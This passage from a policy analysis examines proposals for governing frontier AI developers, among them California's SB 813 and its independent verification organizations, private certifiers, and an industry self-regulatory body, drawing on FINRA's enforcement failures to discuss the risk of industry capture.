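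This plan would solve the legal problem for the companies that sign, but it would not bind those that stay out, and a later president could withdraw the government's support. Still, it would be a way to write and try out a first set of tests while Congress debates. It would require little of anyone, and someone in government would read the Forum's recommendations.

### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 proposed a different inducement, protection from lawsuits. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2025. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the bill's private certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the version of 26 March 2025, in which the state attorney general would designate at least one multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). An applicant would submit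 a plan for auditing models, dealing with dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and collecting incident reports from developers. The attorney general would assess the applicant's plan, staff and independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. A designation would last three years.

Certification would be optional. To obtain it, a developer would have to show the MRO that it took "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release, and disclose the risks and incidents it found. In return, the developer and businesses that used its model would have a defense against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. In an example from the committee's analysis, a company installs certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them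 killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation on five grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it systematically failed to follow the plan;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- a model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

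The attorney general would have had trouble learning about most of these. The bill provided no way to monitor the MRO except an annual report and an audit of its independence, which the MRO would conduct itself.

At the hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but a plaintiff could rebut this presumption with evidence. The amended bill no longer protected businesses that used the model. Even so, it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May.

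McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 with a new structure. A state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would still certify models and withdraw certificates. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits in its summary of the new provisions, though Thomas wrote in April that IVOs could still grant liability benefits. By July the commission had seven seats and would also write a minimum standard for compliance with California law and an advanced standard for systems that went substantially further. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The bill that the Assembly passed on 30 August, by 67 votes to 6, no longer included the commission or either set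 of standards. The Senate accepted the changes with no votes against, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

| | March 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | MRO | IVO | IVO | IVO |
| Who designates it | Attorney general | New state commission | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
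| Source of the standards | Each MRO's plan | Each IVO's plan | The commission | Methods each IVO proposes, subject to the agency's criteria |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Defense unless misconduct was intentional; later a presumption of due care | None in the official summary | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. An applicant must set out its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, failure to follow standards, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity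 and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Harm from a model that the IVO approved is no longer a separate ground.

Developers can operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a very small reward for being audited, given that a company could already tell a court it had met good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California argued when opposing the original bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, so the state has not yet designated any IVOs.

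Losing the liability shield made the bill easier to pass. In January its listed opponents included consumer lawyers and children's advocates as well as business groups. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed only business groups against it. But the shield was the main reason for a developer to take part. The trade group TechNet complained as early as January that the framework lacked clear incentives. The remaining incentive is that customers, insurers or government buyers might prefer a system that an IVO has assessed, but they may not if it is easy to become an IVO. BSA, a software industry association, objected in August that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs.

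### One compulsory body or several optional ones

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for the original exchange. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote it, though he presented the views as his own. Under his plan, government would authorize private bodies to check that developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over what users did with their models. SB 813's first version gave broader protection, which also covered accidents that no user intended. Ball's plan might protect a developer whose customer used a model for fraud, but his summary does not include protection for damage the model caused without any misuse.

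Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models. He argues that developers update their models almost weekly, and that a threshold set for today's best models will soon cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. An overseer of the whole company could examine its research, its internal processes and the models it uses only in-house. In April 2025, by contrast, McNerney agreed that MROs under SB 813 should certify specific models and applications, not the firms behind them. Each certificate would then have needed renewal after a sufficiently large update.

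Under Ball's plan, government could authorize as many bodies as it saw fit, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. His best argument for this is that nobody yet knows which tests predict dangerous behavior, so a single body that chose badly would impose its mistake on every developer. If several bodies use different methods, the others can learn from a failure at one. Membership would also be optional, and developers could remain under ordinary liability law instead, so a body that demanded a lot of paperwork for little benefit would lose members.

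But the certifiers' customers are the companies they judge. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a race to the bottom, in which MROs lower their standards to attract business. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against this. In Thomas's account of private governance, the safeguard is that one member's safety lapse can lead the government to decertify the whole body, and all its members then lose their liability shield. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a strict body with careful members. Thomas objects that the system is also supposed to allow small bodies for specialized uses, where a company has few peers to restrain it. Requiring a minimum number of members would fix this, but the result would be close to an SRO without the agency oversight and public rulemaking.

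The small number of frontier developers strengthens his point. He expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, so if each body needed at least six, there would be room for only two. Decertifying either could remove the shield from half the industry, and a regulator might hesitate to do that over one company's mistake. Competition among certifiers makes more sense for the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models than for the few companies that train the most powerful ones.

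Thomas objected that SB 813 gave AI companies no direct role in setting its standards, which he said would leave the certifiers short of inside knowledge and slow to adapt. The final law partly addresses this by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. He also argued that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race between developers. This criticism applies more strongly to the final law than to the version he was describing, because the final law offers developers so little in return for taking part.

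Supporters answer that flexible standards can spread without compulsion. Fathom, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' report, compares IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, and with LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. FASB is a poor example of optional, competing standards, because public companies in the United States have to follow its rules. LEED is voluntary, but a builder who ignores it does not put the whole public at risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the July version, made a better argument that independent experts should write and update the standards, because technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. That is a good reason to keep the details out of legislation, but an SRO would also keep them out.

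For the most dangerous capabilities, the case for compulsion is stronger, because the public's safety depends heavily on the least careful developer. Ball's argument for experiment still holds up well for testing methods, and compulsion can leave room for it. Thomas himself would allow an SRO to use outside auditors if it set easily verified requirements for their process.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year. CAISI would license the IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their findings and discipline those that broke the rules. The Illinois legislature had already passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI and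 Anthropic supported it.

A large developer could not opt out under either bill, but it could still look for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests funding evaluators through government or a pool, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. A regulator could go further and assign each developer's auditor, which would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one but would also end much of the competition that Ball wanted.

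## Enforcement and the risk of industry capture

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals. He gives the example of a model that crosses a threshold for biological risk and goes on sale without the further tests that the rules require. Neither Google nor Hassabis explains who would take such a model off the market or what its developer would pay. Only Thomas's plan is detailed enough to show how the case would be resolved.

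### From a missing test to a federal court

The SRO would notice this violation quickly, because the model is on sale and the test results are missing. A violation would be harder to detect if the developer used the model only inside the company, or ran the first test carelessly and got a score just under the threshold. In those cases, examiners would audit the developer. Thomas would keep the examiners separate from the staff who design the tests.

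If the developer contested the finding, the two sides would try to reach a settlement that fixed the problem, and only the rare disputes they could not settle would go to formal adjudication. This process suits an honest disagreement about what a test result means, but not a deliberate violation. The obvious fix for skipped tests is to run them, which the developer was already required to do, and by then it has had weeks or months of sales that a more careful competitor gave up. Unless the settlement takes away that gain, skipping the tests makes business sense.

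In April, Thomas would have let the SRO impose even the heaviest penalties, including a ban on operating in extreme cases. By July he expected limited budgets to leave heavy penalties to the supervising agency. The SRO would impose lighter ones, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. This division fits better with the Fifth Circuit's ruling against private enforcement. But if a developer skipped its tests, the SRO might order more tests, while an agency whose head the president can dismiss would decide whether to suspend the model. Even a suspension would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's parameters, because other people could keep running their copies.

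The developer could appeal an adjudicated decision to the SRO's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. Some board members would come from competing companies, which might gain from a suspension or fear the precedent. Thomas sets no time limit for any stage. A model earns much of its money before its successor comes out, so a developer that can keep selling the model during an appeal has a strong incentive to use all three appeals.

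The SRO would also need a reason to start a case against one of its own members. Thomas expects rivals to want each other examined, since every rule costs some companies more than others. That may be true, but a dozen companies that each expect to be examined in turn could learn not to push for cases against one another. The agency's powers to punish a negligent SRO and to bring cases itself are more dependable incentives.

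### What FINRA has done with its powers

FINRA punishes its members. In an average year between 2004 and 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled 21 firms, banned 433 brokers and collected about $97 million in fines, according to the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009). Enforcement actions reached a record 1,147 in 2015 and later fell sharply, InvestmentNews reported in *Critics question Finra as watchdog's caseload plunges*.

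Critics say that FINRA's penalties are too small and that the largest firms get off lightly. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages would rather pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that it favors the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Bennett's complaint is the most worrying for AI, because he ran enforcement and because frontier developers are much richer than most brokerages. A fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter a company that spends billions on a model. Fines would have to rise with the developer's revenue, or with what it earned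 from the model.

FINRA can also be very slow. In November 2026 it fined Spartan Capital, a small New York brokerage, $1 million and ordered it to repay customers $2.18 million over sales made in 2021. *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million, charges pre-IPO fraud, Reg BI violations* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the firm sold 186 customers about $24 million of investments in companies that had not yet listed their shares, at undisclosed markups of 13% to 36%. Its majority owner got a two-year suspension and a $25,000 fine. An AI developer would have replaced the offending model many times in those five years.

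FINRA's rule on "restricted" firms is another test of its willingness to act. Every year FINRA counts events such as regulatory actions, customer claims and links to expelled firms, and compares each brokerage with others of its size. A brokerage with a bad enough record may have to put money in a locked account, and since June 2023 FINRA's public database is supposed to show the "restricted" label. Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, reports that nine months later SLCG Economic Consulting checked the entries for nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found no labels. Kahn adds that SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

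SLCG often testifies for investors who sue brokerages, and it had only public information. FINRA told Rozen that its evaluation was "ongoing" and would not say whether it had identified any firms. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* had explained that the process has many steps so that the burdens fall only on the firms of most concern. In one step, a firm that crosses the threshold for the first time gets 30 days to dismiss enough brokers to get back under it. Lawyers told Rozen that their clients had done all they could to avoid the label. The empty list is therefore partly a sign that the threat worked, though the dismissed brokers could look for jobs elsewhere.

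By 2026 FINRA was using the rule, but slowly. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026), a hearing officer ruled on 29 June to uphold the label and a $133,000 deposit, nearly 13 months after FINRA measured the firm's record. Kelly's *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) reports that FINRA had already expelled the firm on 17 June in a settlement over churning (excessive trading to earn commissions). Spartan Capital was supposed to deposit $1,851,000, but in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), another hearing officer in July sent the matter back for reconsideration.

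A firm that asks for a hearing keeps the label while it waits for the decision, but usually has to deposit no more than a quarter of the money. This would be worth copying in an AI SRO, which could impose part of a penalty during an appeal, for example by letting the developer sell the model only to vetted customers.

### Madoff, Stanford and repeat offenders

FINRA has also missed very large frauds. Bernard Madoff spent decades paying old investors with new investors' money, a Ponzi scheme that caused an estimated $64 billion in losses. FINRA or its predecessor examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Madoff kept the fraudulent advisory business on a separate floor, with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA it did not exist.

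The committee that reviewed the case, led by Charles Bowsher, consisted of public members of FINRA's own board. It put much of the blame on FINRA's lack of authority over investment advice and recommended that FINRA ask Congress for more, which was a convenient conclusion for FINRA. But it also found that routine examinations relied almost entirely on what firms said about themselves, and it wanted examiners to check members' data against outside sources, such as banks. An AI SRO that accepted developers' own test results would repeat this mistake, so it should run at least some of the tests itself.

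FINRA's handling of Allen Stanford is harder to excuse. Between 2003 and 2005 its predecessor heard from at least five credible sources that his certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which sent a five-page letter calling the returns "too good to be true". Staff in Dallas cut the investigation short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and did not send the letter to senior management until December 2008. Little happened apart from a $10,000 fine over advertising, and FINRA did not open a fraud investigation until January 2008. The amount invested grew from about $1.5 billion in October 2004 to $7.2 billion when the SEC stopped the scheme in February 2009.

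In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, Ketchum accepted that the examination program had shortcomings and promised a more comprehensive response to fraud. Management planned a special fraud unit, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after Madoff's scheme collapsed. AI examiners could face the same kind of uncertainty about jurisdiction that arose in Dallas. They might be unsure whether they have the right to investigate a model that a developer uses only internally, or a product that combines several companies' models. The statute would need to settle this in advance.

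*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) gives a broader picture of misconduct than the scandals do. It uses FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, and counts only six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including regulatory offenses, crimes and disputes that the customer won. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, typically at firms that employed more people with similar records.

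FINRA can bar repeat offenders for life, so their number counts against it. But Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC. Most of those advisers also belong to FINRA, so the finding doesn't cleanly compare self-regulation with government regulation, but it suggests that adding the SEC as a direct regulator was not enough to remove the problem.

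The SEC's own examiners missed Madoff too. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that they never obtained independent trading data, which would probably have shown that his trades were fictitious. The SEC could also have acted on its suspicions about Stanford without FINRA's permission, but it took more than three years to stop him. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. The cost argument is much weaker for AI. FINRA saves the government from examining thousands of brokerages, but an agency could examine a dozen AI developers itself if it could hire the staff.

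### How a dozen companies could capture an SRO

The small membership also changes the risk of capture. Thomas thinks that a dozen frontier developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and that nobody could hide among them as Madoff did, but he accepts that each would have far more political influence than a typical brokerage. A regulator would also hesitate to expel one of them, because a ban could disrupt the many businesses that depend on its models.

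The most obvious way for developers to influence an SRO is through its funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits competing certifiers better than a compulsory SRO, because a developer could not switch SROs the way a bond issuer could switch rating agencies. But members could still press the SRO to keep its budget small.

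Thomas proposes funding the organization through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. This is better than membership fees because no developer could threaten to stop paying, and because the levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers. The money would still depend on the industry, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest providers of computing power and all three build AI models. The lower limit is the most valuable part of the plan because it would protect the examiners' budget from both the companies and a hostile supervising agency.

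Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and separate defining safety from testing for it. Only funders outside the industry would be allowed to pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organization. Writing standards costs much less than running tests on frontier models, so philanthropists or Congress could fund it. The proposal addresses the most damaging kind of capture, in which a company honestly passes a test that its own money has made too easy. Companies would still have some influence, because many of the people qualified to write the standards work for them.

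Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. On a board with those numbers, industry governors who vote together need only two independent votes for a majority. As rivals, they would often disagree, but they all have an interest in cheaper tests and smaller fines. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from the public's priorities. A governor who hopes for a job at an AI company might satisfy a rule against current business ties and still be reluctant to offend the company.

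In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a board seat. He now prefers elections, which keep the board small enough to work and make it harder for one company to push through rules that favor it. But he would let founding developers keep their seats until membership passed a set number. Reaching that number might take years in an industry with perhaps a dozen members.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors has a more serious weakness. A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, but each would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. He wants governors whom the industry respects, and the agency could veto a poor choice, but the companies could still block anyone likely to be hard on them. It would be safer to let the companies comment on candidates and leave the vote to the independent governors.

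Industry could also capture the organization through its staff. Under Thomas's proposal, full-time employees who report to the board carry out the examinations, so researchers on loan from the companies only help write the rules. But an examiner who earns about $1 million a year could earn as much in few other places, and most of those are the companies under examination. Thomas does not propose a waiting period before an examiner may join one of them. A waiting period would make recruitment harder, but without one, examiners might go easy on companies they hope to work for.

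He does have a good idea for staff inside the companies. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on safety tests. In the biological-risk case, the developer would then have to find a licensed officer willing to risk their career by approving the release, or release the model without the signature the SRO expects.

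Whistleblower protection would help an officer who refused. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had warned FINRA about Madoff's fraud, and legal protection might have encouraged someone to do so. Protection would not have been enough in the Stanford case, where FINRA had received many warnings. The SRO would therefore have to pass serious reports to the supervising agency as well as to its own staff, so that no single office could suppress them.

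Finally, large companies could write rules that burden newcomers. Small brokerages have complained about FINRA. One owner told InvestmentNews that examiners spent months at a time at his firm while paying too little attention to firms trying to get around the rules. Thomas thinks large companies are less likely to burden newcomers this way in AI than in finance, because compliance costs so little compared with training a frontier model. But a rule can exclude a competitor without being expensive. If the SRO required safeguards that only work when a company keeps its model on its own servers, developers of open-weight models could not comply, however much they spent. Public comment would let them object before the rule took effect, and the agency could strike it down.

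Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the agency. It can veto governors, approve the budget, reject unfair rules and bring cases that the SRO avoids. To do this, it needs examiners who understand frontier models and have sources of information besides the SRO. Its power to enforce the rules directly would not deter violations if it had no staff to use it.

### The case for a government regulator

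If the agency needs its own experts anyway, it might be simpler to let it regulate the companies directly, as Amodei's aviation-style regulator would. In the biological-risk case, one body could then examine the developer, withdraw the model and impose the fine, and the developer would go straight to court if it disagreed. No competitor would vote on the outcome. A government agency would also avoid most of the constitutional doubts about private enforcement.

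Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, rejects self-regulation in general. Kahn reports that he called it "not viable" and said it would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organization LawZero, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. A supervised SRO with compulsory membership could satisfy Bengio, but not Henein.

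Congress has not created an AI regulator of either kind. The draft Great American AI Act takes a middle course by putting the government in charge of standards and penalties and leaving most of the testing to people the government does not have to employ.

Thomas replies that companies can capture agencies too. Companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public rarely sees, and he argues that an SRO would at least give them a formal role in an open process. He also points out that the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt at direct regulation, leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. That example shows that governments need the industry's knowledge, but not that they must give companies votes on enforcement. An agency can consult engineers from AI companies without letting those companies help decide a case against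 a competitor.

His argument about pay and expertise is the stronger part of his reply, and CAISI's recent history supports it. The administration replaced its first choice to lead the office, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. A government that will not employ people from the leading companies avoids one source of capture but loses many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Congress could raise salaries, but it would have more difficulty protecting staff from another dispute within an administration. An SRO that depends on the same agency for its penalties would have that problem too.
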